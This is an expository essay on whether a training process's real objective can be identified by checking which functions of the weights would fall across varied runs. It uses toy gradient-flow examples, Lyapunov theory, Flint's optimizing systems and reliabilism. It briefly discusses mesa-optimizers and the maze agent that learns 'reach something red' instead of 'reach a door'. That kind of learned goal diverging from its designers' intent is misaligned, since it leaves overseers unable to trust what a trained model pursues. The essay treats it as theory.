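# Counterfactual robustness as a test of what a training process really optimizes

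## Why one training run does not show what training optimizes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the procedure that sets them. Usually, the people building the network write a loss function, which takes the weights and returns one number for how badly the network does on a collection of examples. They then run an algorithm that changes the weights a little at a time to reduce this number. Most people would say that this procedure optimizes the loss function in the code.

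Many functions of the weights decrease during a single training run, and the loss is only one of them, so one run does not show which of them training optimizes. Under a proposed test called counterfactual robustness, the function that training really optimizes is the one that would still have decreased if the starting weights, the data, the random choices or the settings had been different. No published work appears to state the test under this name, but its ideas come from older work in optimization theory, AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend) and the philosophy of dispositions, which studies tendencies that a thing has even when nothing triggers them, such as the fragility of a glass.

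### Weights, loss and trajectory

Suppose a network is trained to identify what photographs show. Its weights start as random numbers, so its first guesses are useless. The loss function scores each guess against the right answer and averages the scores over the training examples. If the examples are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes the training objective this way, as a function from the weights to a number, with the training data "baked in".

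The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. It is computed by backpropagation, which, as IBM's *What is a loss function?* explains, starts from the loss and works backwards through the network, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed. Each step of gradient descent then replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss L and η is the learning rate, a small positive number. Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

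When there are many examples, calculating the full gradient at every step takes too much computation. Practitioners therefore estimate it from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the examples, and draw a new one for each step. Training therefore depends on chance through the mini-batches as well as the starting weights. Programmers control both with a random seed, a number that initializes the computer's random number generator. A different seed gives different starting weights and a different order of examples.

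A training run is one execution of a general procedure, the training process. The run takes particular starting weights to final weights, and the sequence of weights from start to finish is its trajectory. Two researchers can agree on every detail of a run and still describe the process behind it differently. One may call it gradient descent on this dataset at this learning rate, while the other calls it gradient descent on whatever dataset someone supplies.

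The stated loss, the function in the training code, often stands in for something else that its designers want. IBM's explanation points out that the ultimate aim is good performance on new examples, not on the training examples. The lecture notes *Training Optimization 1* add that many loss functions have no useful derivatives, so people using gradient descent optimize a different quantity. This gap between what designers want and the loss they write down is well known. Counterfactual robustness concerns a separate gap, between the stated loss and what the training procedure reliably lowers.

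### The objective of the process and the goal of the model

The finished network may also pursue an objective of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the terms that most later work on AI alignment uses for this. It distinguishes a system's "purpose", which is what the system is optimized to do, from its "goal", which is what the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap has a purpose because a designer searched through possible caps for one that would hold water in, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. In machine learning, the learning algorithm is the base optimizer. If training produces a network that runs its own search, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

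Biological evolution, to a first approximation, selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness. It produced human brains, which plan and search, but humans mostly do not care how common their alleles become, and some decide to have no children. Knowing what evolution selected for therefore does not tell us what a person wants. Similarly, the test of counterfactual robustness applies to the training process, and knowing what that process optimizes does not settle what goals the trained model has.

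Hubinger and colleagues define the base objective as "whatever criterion the base optimizer was using to select between different possible systems". This wording is broad. If gradient descent reliably ended at small weights where large ones would have fitted the data just as well, smallness would look like part of the criterion, even if nobody had put that tendency into the code. Yet elsewhere in the paper they treat the base objective as something programmers specify, and they discuss inductive biases (leanings toward some solutions over others, above all toward simple ones) as features of the base optimizer, not of its objective. They even count an explicit penalty on the weights as one of these biases, although programmers commonly write such a penalty into the loss. This matters little for their purposes, since they are worried about the network that comes out of training. But anyone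 asking what the training process optimizes still has to work out what the selection criterion is.

### Two weights and two starts

A network small enough to solve by hand shows why looking at a run does not settle the matter. It has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by one and then by the other. The input is always 1 and the wanted output is always 1, so the loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)².

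This loss is zero for every pair of weights whose product is 1. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) uses it as the smallest model in which two layers can split the same product between them in different ways. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021) also starts from this loss, with an arbitrary target in place of 1.

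The calculation is simplest under gradient flow, the continuous path that gradient descent follows as the steps become infinitely small. The gradient has the entries (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b, so a moves at the rate −(ab − 1)b and b at the rate −(ab − 1)a. It follows that a² and b² both change at the rate −2ab(ab − 1). Since they change equally, their difference a² − b² stays constant for the whole run. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) contains the further observation that gradient flow on this loss conserves nothing else, apart from quantities computed from a² − b² itself. (Steps of finite size break the constancy, as Hofmann shows.)

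We can calculate the end of the run from a² − b² without simulating it. For any two numbers, (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)². At the end ab = 1, so a² + b² equals the square root of (a² − b²)² + 4. Min and colleagues also show that the loss falls at a rate of 2(a² + b²) times its current size, so an initial imbalance between the two weights guarantees that the loss shrinks to zero at least exponentially fast.

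| | Run from (2, 1) | Run from (2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| a² − b², constant | 3 | 3.99 |
| Final weights | (1.817, 0.550) | (2.056, 0.486) |
| Loss | 0.5 → 0 | 0.32 → 0 |
| a² + b² | 5 → 3.606 | 4.01 → 4.463 |

In the run from (2, 1), the loss goes down throughout. So does a² + b², the squared distance of the weights from zero and the usual measure of their size. Someone who saw only this run could say that training reduces the loss or that it shrinks the weights, and both descriptions would fit equally well at every moment. The second description is also plausible, because people often deliberately add a penalty on a² + b² to a loss, and theorists have found cases where training keeps small some function that appears nowhere in the code, called an implicit regularizer.

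The run from (2, 0.1) distinguishes the two descriptions, because the loss again falls to zero but the weights grow. By the rates above, a² + b² changes at the rate −4ab(ab − 1), which is negative when the product ab is above 1 and positive when it lies between 0 and 1. The shrinking in the run from (2, 1) was therefore a by-product of its starting point, where the product is 2 and training lowers it to 1 by making both weights smaller. From (2, 0.1) the product has to rise from 0.2, and training raises it by making both weights larger.

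The toy run from (2, 1) does give some evidence that training was not minimizing the weights. It came to rest at a² + b² = 3.606, although (1, 1) also has zero loss and a sum of squares of only 2. But this evidence depends on the run coming to rest, and people often stop training large networks while the loss is still falling. If stopping short of a minimum counted against an objective in those runs, it would count against the stated loss as well.

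### Other functions that fit

Shrinking the weights is only one of the rival objectives that fit the run from (2, 1). The weights a and b, the sum a + b and the product ab each fall along that run too, but all four rise along the run from (2, 0.1). For any trajectory that never returns to the same point, one can also define a function that equals the remaining path length at each point on the path and takes any values elsewhere. This function falls along the run by construction. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about behaviour, remarking that one can always credit a bottle cap with the objective of doing exactly what it does and learn nothing from it. Because so many functions fit a single run, such a fit is weak evidence of what training optimizes.

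Some rival accounts of what training optimizes are harder to rule out. *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, an online essay, treats gradient descent itself as the optimizer. Gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, which can be at the lowest point of the loss, at a poor local minimum, or at a saddle point, where the loss is level but not at a minimum. Because the gradient is zero at all of these points, the essay proposes that the "true objective" is the size of the gradient, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

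In the two-weight example that sum is |ab − 1|(|a| + |b|). It falls steadily along both runs, from 3 to 0 and from 1.68 to 0, so the two starts that ruled out a² + b² do not rule it out. A start at (0.1, 0.1) does. The loss falls steadily from 0.490 to 0 as the weights move toward (1, 1), but the size of the gradient first climbs from 0.198 to about 0.770, because the loss is almost flat near (0, 0) and steeper further along the path. The essay's writer later conceded in the comments that this form of the objective was wrong, and also that it was not unique, since rescaling it or adding a constant gives another function that orders the weights identically. The stated loss is not unique either, since L² falls whenever L does.

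The same problem arises with the goals of trained models, as a well-known example from Hubinger and colleagues shows. An agent learns to find the door in mazes where the door is always red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, so only a maze with a blue door and some other red object would show which goal the agent had learned. They connect this with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Researchers in that field have long known that behaviour does not determine the reward uniquely. One remedy Hubinger and colleagues cite, from Amin and Singh, is to watch the agent in a range of environments chosen to narrow down the reward. A training run from (2, 1) corresponds to a maze with a red door, and the start at (2, 0.1) to one with a blue door.

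### The proposal

The proposal applies that remedy to training itself. A function of the weights is the objective of a training process if it falls along the actual run and would also have fallen along the runs that the same process would have produced from other starting weights, data, seeds and settings. Such a function is counterfactually robust, and the set of alternative runs is the variation class. The definition still needs to state exactly whether "fall" means at every step, on average or over long stretches. In the two-weight example, a² + b² fails as soon as the variation class includes the run starting at (2, 0.1). The loss passes for every start because its rate of change under gradient flow is −(ab − 1)²(a² + b²), which is never positive.

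The result then depends heavily on which variations the test includes. If it includes only starts with ab above 1, the weights shrink in every run, so a² + b² passes along with the loss. If it includes too wide a range of variations, the loss itself can fail. For example, suppose the data change so that the wanted output is 3, and training starts again from (2, 1). Then ab rises from 2 to 3 and the old loss, ½(ab − 1)², rises from 0.5 to 2, even though the original process was reducing that loss. The natural reply is that the objective is a rule that gives a different function for each dataset, but this requires a reason why the rule may change with the data and must not change with the starting weights.

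It is also not obvious which function passes the test once the variations are fixed. Finite step sizes and mini-batches can both make the stated loss rise from one step to the next, so although it passes cleanly under gradient flow, it may not pass in practical training. The stated loss also doesn't determine which weights a run reaches. Both runs in the table end with zero loss at different weights, which is harmless in this toy example because the two networks compute the same output. The difference can matter in larger networks. *Implicit Bias Matters for Language Models* reports that language models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks, depending partly on which optimization algorithm trained them. If something besides the stated loss consistently steers runs toward some of the weights with equal loss over others, there is a case for including it in the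 objective.

Passing the test may not amount to having a goal. Water runs downhill wherever anyone pours it, so its height would pass over a very wide variation class, but hardly anyone would say that the water is trying to get to the sea. Hubinger and colleagues would exclude water because they require an optimizer to search through possibilities and contain an explicit representation of its objective, and they count learning algorithms as optimizers on that ground. The test requires neither and depends only on what would have happened in other runs. Someone who thinks a goal is just a tendency of the right kind can accept this, but someone who thinks it requires a particular inner structure will say that the test identifies, at most, the function that a goal would be about.

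## The test stated exactly

Informally, a function of the weights passes the test when it would still have fallen if training had gone differently. Anyone who applies the test has to decide which other runs count, how steadily the function must fall, and whether the function may change when the data or settings change.

### Runs, descent and candidates

A training process takes starting weights θ₀, a dataset D, a random seed s and settings h, such as the learning rate, and produces a trajectory of weights θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. A variation class V is a set of combinations of these inputs, including the combination used in the actual run. A function f of the weights passes the test for V if it falls along the trajectory produced by every combination in V.

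This is strict, because one seed in a million would disqualify a function that otherwise always falls. A milder version puts a probability distribution on V and requires f to fall with at least some stated probability, so the result also depends on the distribution. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the sum of squares a² + b² falls throughout a run only if ab starts above 1, ignoring starts where a is exactly −b. If a and b start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, it falls throughout about 10% of runs. If both start between 1 and 2, it falls throughout every run.

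"Fall" can also mean several things:

- **At every step:** f(θₜ₊₁) is below f(θₜ) until the weights stop changing. Under gradient flow, f has a negative rate of change until the weights come to rest.
- **In expectation:** at each step, the average of f(θₜ₊₁) over the mini-batches that training might draw is below f(θₜ).
- **After averaging:** the mean of f over a window of k steps is lower than its mean over the previous window.

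A function that falls at every step, regardless of the mini-batch, also falls in the two weaker senses. The values 5, 3, 4, 2, 3, 1 rise twice but fall after averaging, since the averages of successive pairs are 4, 3 and 2. The averaged sense matters when large steps make the loss go up and down.

To see how descent in expectation works, suppose a model has one weight w and two training examples, with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². The average loss is ½w² + ½, which is lowest at w = 0. Each step follows the gradient of one example, picked at random, with a learning rate of 0.1. From w = 0.5, the next weight is either 0.55 or 0.35, so the average loss either rises from 0.625 to 0.651 or falls to 0.561. The expected loss is 0.606, which is lower than before the step. But from w = 0.1, the expected loss rises slightly, from 0.505 to 0.509. Once w is within about 0.23 of the minimum, the randomness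 in choosing an example raises the expected loss by more than following the average gradient lowers it. The stated loss therefore passes this version of the test only if the test stops once w is that close to the minimum or allows some margin.

The candidate can be a fixed function, such as ½(ab − 1)², or an objective schema, a rule that gives a function of the weights for each dataset and choice of settings. For the two-weight network, the natural schema is ½(ab − y)², where y is the target output in the data. It still passes when y changes from 1 to 3, the change that made the fixed function fail. A schema must not take the starting weights or the seed as inputs. Together with the data and settings, they determine the whole run, so a schema that used them could give each run a function fitted to that run alone.

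### Lyapunov functions

When only the starting weights vary and f must fall at every step, the test is whether f is a strict Lyapunov function, an old idea from the theory of dynamical systems, which studies how a state changes over time under a fixed rule. *Man, Machine, and Mathematics* (2026) writes the rule as ġ = −F(g), where ġ is the rate of change of the state g. A function V is a strict Lyapunov function for this rule if the inner product of ∇V and F is positive wherever F is not zero. By the chain rule, V changes at the rate −∇V · F, so V falls from every start until the system comes to rest. Under gradient flow, F is ∇L, and taking V = L makes the inner product |∇L|², so the loss is a strict Lyapunov function. *Adaptive Susceptibility and Heterogeneity in Contagion Models on Networks* (2019) lists this among the standard properties of gradient systems.

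Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced these functions to study stability. In his theorem, as *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* (2025) states it, a resting point is stable if it has a Lyapunov function around it, and nearby states also converge to it if the function is strict. Any such function is enough to prove stability, but the test of counterfactual robustness also needs a reason to prefer one Lyapunov function to all the others.

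A Lyapunov function of gradient flow can also fail to decrease when training takes finite steps. Consider the loss L = ½(x² + 4y²). Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 4η at each step. With η = 0.6, y is multiplied by −1.4, so the loss rises at every step of a run that starts on the y axis away from the origin, although gradient flow would go straight to the minimum. The same problem arises when people solve differential equations numerically. *Numerical methods that preserve a Lyapunov function for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) looks for stepping methods under which a known Lyapunov function keeps decreasing.

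### Why varying the starting weights is too weak

Under gradient flow on the bowl, x changes at the rate −x and y at the rate −4y. Both x² and y² therefore shrink, so αx² + βy² falls from every start for any positive α and β. If β is four times α, this function is the stated loss up to a constant factor. If β equals α, it is the squared distance to the minimum, up to a constant factor. Varying the starting weights shows where the minimum is but does not determine the ratio of β to α, which sets how much an error in y matters compared with an error in x. The loss and the squared distance rank some points differently. The point (2, 0) has a lower loss than (0, 1.5), 2 against 4.5, but is further from the minimum, with a squared distance of 4 against 2.25.

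The squared distance to the minimum, |θ − θ\*|², passes the test for every convex loss that has a minimum θ\*. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. The squared distance changes at the rate −2∇L(θ) · (θ − θ\*). Convexity makes this at most −2(L(θ) − L(θ\*)), which is negative wherever the loss is above its lowest value. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so the squared distance may well fail the test for them.

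The remaining path length is a rival that doesn't need convexity. Let R(θ) be the length of the path that gradient flow would still travel from θ. A run uses up its path as it goes, so R falls at exactly the speed at which the weights move, on every run of finite length. In the bowl,

R(x, y) = ∫₀¹ √(x² + 16y²u⁶) du.

From (2, 1) this comes to about 2.42, slightly more than the straight-line distance of 2.24. If the test allows schemas, varying the dataset doesn't rule out R either, because the schema "the length still to travel under gradient flow on dataset D" falls for every dataset.

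One can even repair a candidate that has failed. The sum of squares a² + b² failed for the two-weight network because it rises when training starts at (2, 0.1). Let M be the largest value a² + b² takes from the current moment to the end of the run. From (2, 1), M always equals the current value of a² + b² and falls from 5 to 3.606. From (2, 0.1), M stays at 4.463. M can never rise, because it covers less of the run as training proceeds. Adding the loss to M gives a function that falls strictly from every start.

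*Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (2017) uses the same trick in proving a general theorem that goes back to the mathematician Charles Conley. As Liu (2007) summarizes it in *The random case of Conley's theorem*, every flow on a compact space (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) has a function that is constant on chain recurrent orbits and strictly decreases along all others. A state is chain recurrent if one can get back to it by following the flow for long stretches and making arbitrarily small jumps between them (*Nash, Conley, and Computation*, 2022). Resting points and cycles are examples. The space of weights is not compact and training with mini-batches is random, but Liu extends the result to random systems and then to spaces that are not compact.

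Lyapunov's theorem also has converses, by which stability implies that a Lyapunov function exists. *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* (2021) shows that, under suitable conditions, one can also choose in advance how fast the function decreases. In the bowl, the function is the remaining path length if the chosen rate is the speed of the weights, and the loss if the rate is the square of the speed.

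Conley's theorem applies to rules that nobody designed to minimize anything, so the existence of some function that decreases from every starting point is almost no evidence that a training rule has an objective.

### Ways of narrowing the list

L² and other increasing functions of the loss rank all possible weights in the same order as the loss, so we can count them and the loss as one objective. The squared distance and the remaining path length rank the weights differently, so we have to handle them another way.

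The remaining path length R looks like a cheat because its definition refers to the training process it is supposed to explain. Requiring a definition that doesn't mention training wouldn't exclude R in the bowl, where the integral above provides one, or x² + y², which never mentioned training. The stated loss can also be defined in terms of training. Under gradient flow it falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, so in any run that ends with zero loss, the current loss equals the squared speed added up over the rest of the run. Since one function can have definitions of both kinds, the requirement has to apply to the shortest or most natural definition, which makes it a preference for simple functions. In the bowl that preference doesn't help the stated loss, because x² + y² is at least as simple as ½(x² + 4y²). It probably helps more with a large network, where a short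 program computes the loss and there may be no way to compute R except by simulating the rest of training.

Another option is to exclude contrived functions directly. Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, needed to do this when they asked whether an implicit regularizer could account for the solutions that stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on randomly drawn examples) finds in convex problems. They call a regularizer r admissible if it meets these conditions:

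- Its lowest value is zero, which is only a convention.
- It is not constant away from the origin. Their algorithms all start at the origin and may simply stay there, so a preference for that one point would be uninteresting.
- For every point w and every margin ε, there is a neighbourhood of w in which r stays above r(w) − ε. They call this upper semi-continuity, though the inequality is the one that mathematicians usually call lower semi-continuity.

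The last condition excludes a function that is 1 on a negligible but dense set of points the algorithm never reaches, and 0 everywhere else. Without this condition, one could claim that the algorithm is biased toward low values of the function, because it always ends where the function is 0. The function violates the condition because every point with the value 1 has points with the value 0 arbitrarily close to it. Dauber and colleagues explain that a regularizer that penalizes a point should also penalize points very near it.

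These conditions rule out pathological functions but none of the serious alternatives to the loss. In the bowl, x² + y² and R are both continuous, have a minimum of zero and vary away from the origin. Even a function tailored to one observed run, equal to the remaining length on that run's path and 100 everywhere else, is admissible if the path is shorter than 100. Varying the starting weights rules out this function, because it stays at 100 along other runs instead of falling. Admissibility therefore works best as a supplement to the test. Dauber and colleagues use it to show that no single admissible regularizer explains, for every convex problem, which solution the algorithm reaches.

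They also remark that almost any plausible algorithm is biased toward something, if only toward weights inside a ball of a certain size. They therefore ask how much a regularizer narrows down the possible weights. For a given output, they consider all the weights that do at least as well on both the loss and the regularizer. If arbitrary weights from this set could still do badly on new data, the regularizer doesn't explain why the algorithm does well. Similarly, a function can pass the test of counterfactual robustness even if knowing it helps little in predicting where training ends up.

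### Changing the update rule

A stronger remedy is to vary the update rule too. Suppose the weights of the bowl move with velocity −P∇L instead of −∇L, where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Practical optimizers often rescale the gradient in a similar way. The loss still falls, at the rate ∇L · P∇L, but the squared distance x² + y² may rise. For example, suppose P has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and the weights start at (2, −1), where the gradient is (2, −4). Their velocity is then (1.6, 2.2), so the loss falls at the rate 5.6 while x² + y² rises at the rate 2.

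A function f passes for every such P only if its gradient points the same way as ∇L everywhere, so that f falls exactly when L falls. If the two gradients point in different directions somewhere, some velocity lowers L and raises f there, and some matrix P produces that velocity. This result would show that training optimizes the stated loss, if there were an independent reason to vary the rule in this way.

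The family of rules −P∇L was built from L, but someone who thinks the real objective is the squared distance, S = x² + y², can build the family −P∇S instead. Ordinary gradient flow on L belongs to both families, because its velocity (−x, −4y) is −P∇S when P has ½ and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Within the second family, S always falls and L sometimes rises. More generally, *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* reports that, under mild technical assumptions, any system with a Lyapunov function V can be rewritten as a "linear-gradient system", in which the velocity is a matrix multiplied by the gradient of V. Under those assumptions, the observed rule can be described as a rescaled descent of any of its Lyapunov functions.

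The best reason for choosing the family −P∇L is that its variations resemble changes programmers really make. When they switch optimizers, they usually keep the code that computes the loss and its gradient, and change only how the update uses that gradient. Nobody would run −P∇S without first deciding to minimize S. However, choosing this family means deciding in advance that any implicit regularizer peculiar to one optimizer belongs to the optimizer and not to the objective.

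### Flint's optimizing systems

The closest published idea to this test is the definition of an optimizing system in *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020). An optimizing system tends to move toward a small target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when someone disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², with an initial guess of 1 and a step size of 0.001. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the program still moves toward the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change.

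The basin serves as the variation class. Plain gradient descent with a fixed step size depends only on the current weights, so overwriting them has the same effect as starting a new run from the new weights. A review published with the essay makes the more general point that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because any disturbance that leaves the system in the basin is already covered. The extent of the basin does matter. Flint counts every number the computer can store as a possible starting guess, but his program goes to −√2 from a guess of −1, and from 30 it jumps to −77.8 and then diverges. It reliably finds √2 only from positive guesses below about 15.8.

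Flint's definition depends on where runs end, whereas counterfactual robustness concerns a function that decreases during the run. In the bowl, the loss and the squared distance have the same minimum, so they correspond to the same target and Flint's definition can't distinguish them. This is a disadvantage if we want to know what training optimizes when it stops early. The review objects that a target set only divides states into good and bad, while a function can grade them. But if we replace the target set with a function, the trivial candidates qualify again.

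Flint avoids many trivial cases by requiring the target set to be small compared with the basin. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water starts inside and ends inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin. The universe moves toward maximum entropy, but nearly all of its configurations already have close to maximum entropy, so Flint concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one.

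Whether the target set is "small" depends on how we count. If we count arrangements of particles, a metal bar with an even temperature can be in an enormous number of states. If we count temperature patterns, evenness is one pattern among a great many, and a bar whose temperature evens out looks like a powerful optimizer. We can also make the basin as large as we like by adding dummy variables that the system always resets to zero. In the two-weight network, the comparison fails because the target set is the curve ab = 1, which has zero area and is therefore infinitely smaller than any basin with positive area.

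*Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, notes that optimizing systems still have no accepted formal definition. It also discusses the trivial claim that a system was optimizing for exactly the outcome it reached, which Hubinger and colleagues raised about bottle caps. The wiki's writers don't consider this a serious challenge, but they expect a good definition to deal with it. Counterfactual robustness does so by considering runs from other starting points. In the two-weight network, a run can end at the same point as the run from (2, 1) only if it starts with a² − b² = 3, so "reach this point" fails the test when other starting points are included.

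Very simple systems with attractors, such as a ball rolling into a valley, also satisfy most definitions. The wiki accepts this and describes agents as the more interesting class of optimizers. The review of Flint's essay is less willing to accept so broad a class, which would group pandemics and runaway global warming with dangerous AI. The review proposes that agency is optimization plus learning, meaning an agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in.

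Flint tells these systems apart by a narrower criterion he calls retargetability. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. Training code is highly retargetable, since changing the desired output sends the same program toward a different curve of solutions. An objective schema, unlike a fixed function, can describe this behaviour.

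## Which variations count

Unlike a fixed function, an objective schema can follow a change in the data, but this counts against the fixed function only if the test should vary the data. Whether the test should vary a feature is also a question for every other part of a run. These are the possible changes, roughly from smallest to largest: different starting weights, a different seed, a fresh sample of examples, another dataset, another learning rate or batch size, another update rule, another architecture (the arrangement of weights in the network) or another loss.

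### From starting weights to architecture

Varying the starting weights rules out functions fitted to one path and, in the two-weight network, a² + b², but the remaining path length passes this test as well as the stated loss does. The result also depends on how the starting weights are chosen. If a and b always start between 0 and 1, "training makes the weights larger" is as robust a description as "training reduces the loss".

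A new seed changes which examples each step uses. In the one-weight model with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)², about one seed in a thousand picks the example with target 1 at each of the first ten steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, such a run moves w from 0.5 to 0.83. The loss on that example falls from 0.125 to 0.015, so it looks like the objective. Averaged over all seeds, however, the loss on that example rises from 0.125 to 0.364 in ten steps, while the average loss over both examples falls from 0.625 to 0.538. Varying the seed therefore excludes functions that fell by chance, and it favours the average loss.

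Drawing a fresh sample from the same source distinguishes the training loss from the expected loss on new examples. Suppose the source produces noisy targets that average 1, but the targets in one training set average 1.1. Up to a constant, the training loss is then ½(ab − 1.1)² and the expected loss is ½(ab − 1)². When training starts from (2, 0.1), the product ab rises from 0.2 to 1.1, so the expected loss falls from 0.32 to 0 and then climbs to 0.005. If training stops early, the same expected loss can therefore pass the test for every sample. If each run continues until it fits its own sample, the expected loss fails over the last stretch, and the result shifts toward a schema, in which the objective depends on the sample.

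If the variations include entirely different datasets, no fixed function of the weights passes the test. From (2, 1) with target y = 1, gradient flow on ½(ab − y)² moves the weights (a, b) along the curve a² − b² = 3 to (1.817, 0.550). If training starts at that point with y = 2, the weights move back along the same curve to (2, 1). Any function of a and b that decreases on the first path increases on the second, so none passes for both. The function being descended changes with y, and only its general form, ½(ab − y)², stays the same.

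Varying the learning rate rules out regularities that hold only for infinitely small steps. For example, a² − b² is constant under gradient flow, but each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². The learning rate and batch size also affect how long the stated loss keeps falling. In the one-weight model, the expected loss stops falling when w is about 0.23 from the minimum at a learning rate of 0.1, and about 0.07 from it at 0.01. A batch containing both examples removes this limit. The stated loss therefore tends to describe training best when steps are small and batches are large, while at the other extreme a modified function tends to fit better, or no function fits.

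Changes to the update rule can exclude the squared distance, as the rules −P∇L did, but only if we choose a family of rules built around the loss. The loss can also fail the test if we add momentum, which carries some of the previous step's motion into the next. In a continuous version, the weights have a velocity v that changes at the rate −γv − ∇L, where γ is a positive friction constant. The weights can then overshoot a minimum, which raises the loss. L + ½|v|² always falls while the weights are moving, at the rate γ|v|², like the energy of a ball rolling with friction. But it depends on the velocity as well as the weights, so the test as stated does not cover it.

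Changing the architecture rules out any candidate tied to particular weights, since a² − b² is undefined for a network with three layers. This leaves rules that apply to any network, such as the squared difference between output and target. EleutherAI mentions a similar possible constraint, that an objective should not distinguish between models that behave identically on all inputs. This would exclude the remaining path length. The weights (2, 1) and (√2, √2) have the same product and therefore compute the same output, but gradient flow with y = 1 still has to travel about 0.49 from the first and 0.59 from the second. However, the constraint also excludes weight penalties that programmers deliberately wrote into the loss, and it excludes every implicit regularizer that favours small weights before anyone has looked at the evidence.

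### One run, many types

The main difficulty for the test is that all these variation classes can apply to the same run:

1. A run belongs to many types. The run from (2, 1) is an execution of a particular script, a case of gradient descent on squared error, and a case of gradient methods in general.
2. Each type fixes a different variation class. The script, with its data and settings, allows only new starting weights and seeds. Gradient descent on squared error also allows new data and learning rates, and gradient methods in general allow new update rules and losses.
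3. Different functions pass for different classes. Under gradient flow, ½(ab − 1)² passes for the script but fails once y varies. The schema ½(ab − y)² survives new values of y but fails once the loss varies.
4. Nothing in the run itself makes one of these types the right one.

If all this is correct, the question "what does this training process optimize?" has no answer until someone chooses a type. The last premise is the weakest, and philosophers have worked on a very similar claim for decades.

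Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, and only a repeatable type of process can have a rate of success. These events belong to many types, including forming beliefs by sight, recognizing trees by their leaves and identifying trees behind a solid obstruction (here, the window). Some of these types are far more reliable than others, so we can't use reliabilism to judge Smith's belief until we specify which type matters. Similarly, a training run happens only once, and we can say what would have happened in other runs only by treating it as an instance of a type.

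Conee and Feldman require a solution to be principled, to give defensible verdicts and to avoid building the verdict into the description of the type. Recognizing only two types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence, would break the last requirement, and reliability would play no part in the verdict. Choosing the family −P∇L because its members reduce L has the same fault. The demand for defensible verdicts is harder to apply to training. Epistemologists can check a proposal against beliefs that nearly everyone considers justified, but there are few agreed cases of what a training process optimizes, and the obvious one, the stated loss, is in dispute.

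Looking for the one type that is really present doesn't help either. The philosopher William Alston proposed that only one type is psychologically real for each belief. Conee and Feldman reply that when a pot of water boils at sea level, the same events can be accurately described as water boiling at that pressure, water boiling in general, or a liquid boiling. Likewise, "running a particular script" and "gradient descent" are equally accurate descriptions of a training run.

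The narrowest possible type, which includes every detail of the run, is unique but makes the test trivial. Its variation class contains only that run, so every function that fell along the run passes. Reliabilists face a version of this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Dutant and Olsson objected that one proposed rule for choosing types either fails to select a unique type or makes reliability equivalent to truth.

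In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons proposes the solution most similar to a training script with its settings. He identifies the relevant type by the algorithm that produced the belief and the values of its parameters. Parameters are general psychological variables, such as attention, that affect processing in a lawlike way. Differences of "mere content" do not create new types. Lyons suggests that recognizing a dog and recognizing a cat count as one process if no injury could destroy the mechanism for one and leave the other intact.

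Much of this transfers to training. Nobody could disable the training code for y = 3 alone by deleting part of it, which suggests that the data are content and belong in the variation class. This supports the schema over the fixed function. Algorithms are also easier to identify in training than in psychology, because programmers wrote them down. Settings are harder to classify. The learning rate is clearly a parameter, and so, plausibly, is the size of the starting weights, since starting small systematically makes the weights grow. Lyons's scheme would hold both fixed, so "make the weights larger" would pass the test for a process that starts with small weights. He needs such narrow types because beliefs formed in poor light may be less justified than those formed in daylight. Someone who asks what training optimizes may have no comparable reason to hold every setting fixed.

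Alvin Goldman, who developed process reliabilism, thinks we often don't need to specify the type. In his example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots and concludes that she uses some fairly reliable technique, although he couldn't describe it in detail. By the same reasoning, someone who watches many successful training runs can conclude that training reliably reduces something. But this doesn't show which function it reduces, because the answer depends on the type.

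It may also be unclear what counts as one run. Weatherson, in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, points out that each belief corresponds to more than one particular process, even before we ask what types those processes belong to. Suppose training starts at (a, b) = (2, 1) with y = 1 and, after reaching zero loss, continues with y = 3. If these are two runs, the first descends ½(ab − 1)² and the second descends ½(ab − 3)². If they are one run, neither function falls throughout, since the first falls to 0 and then rises to 2, while the second rises from 0.5 to 2 and then falls to 0.

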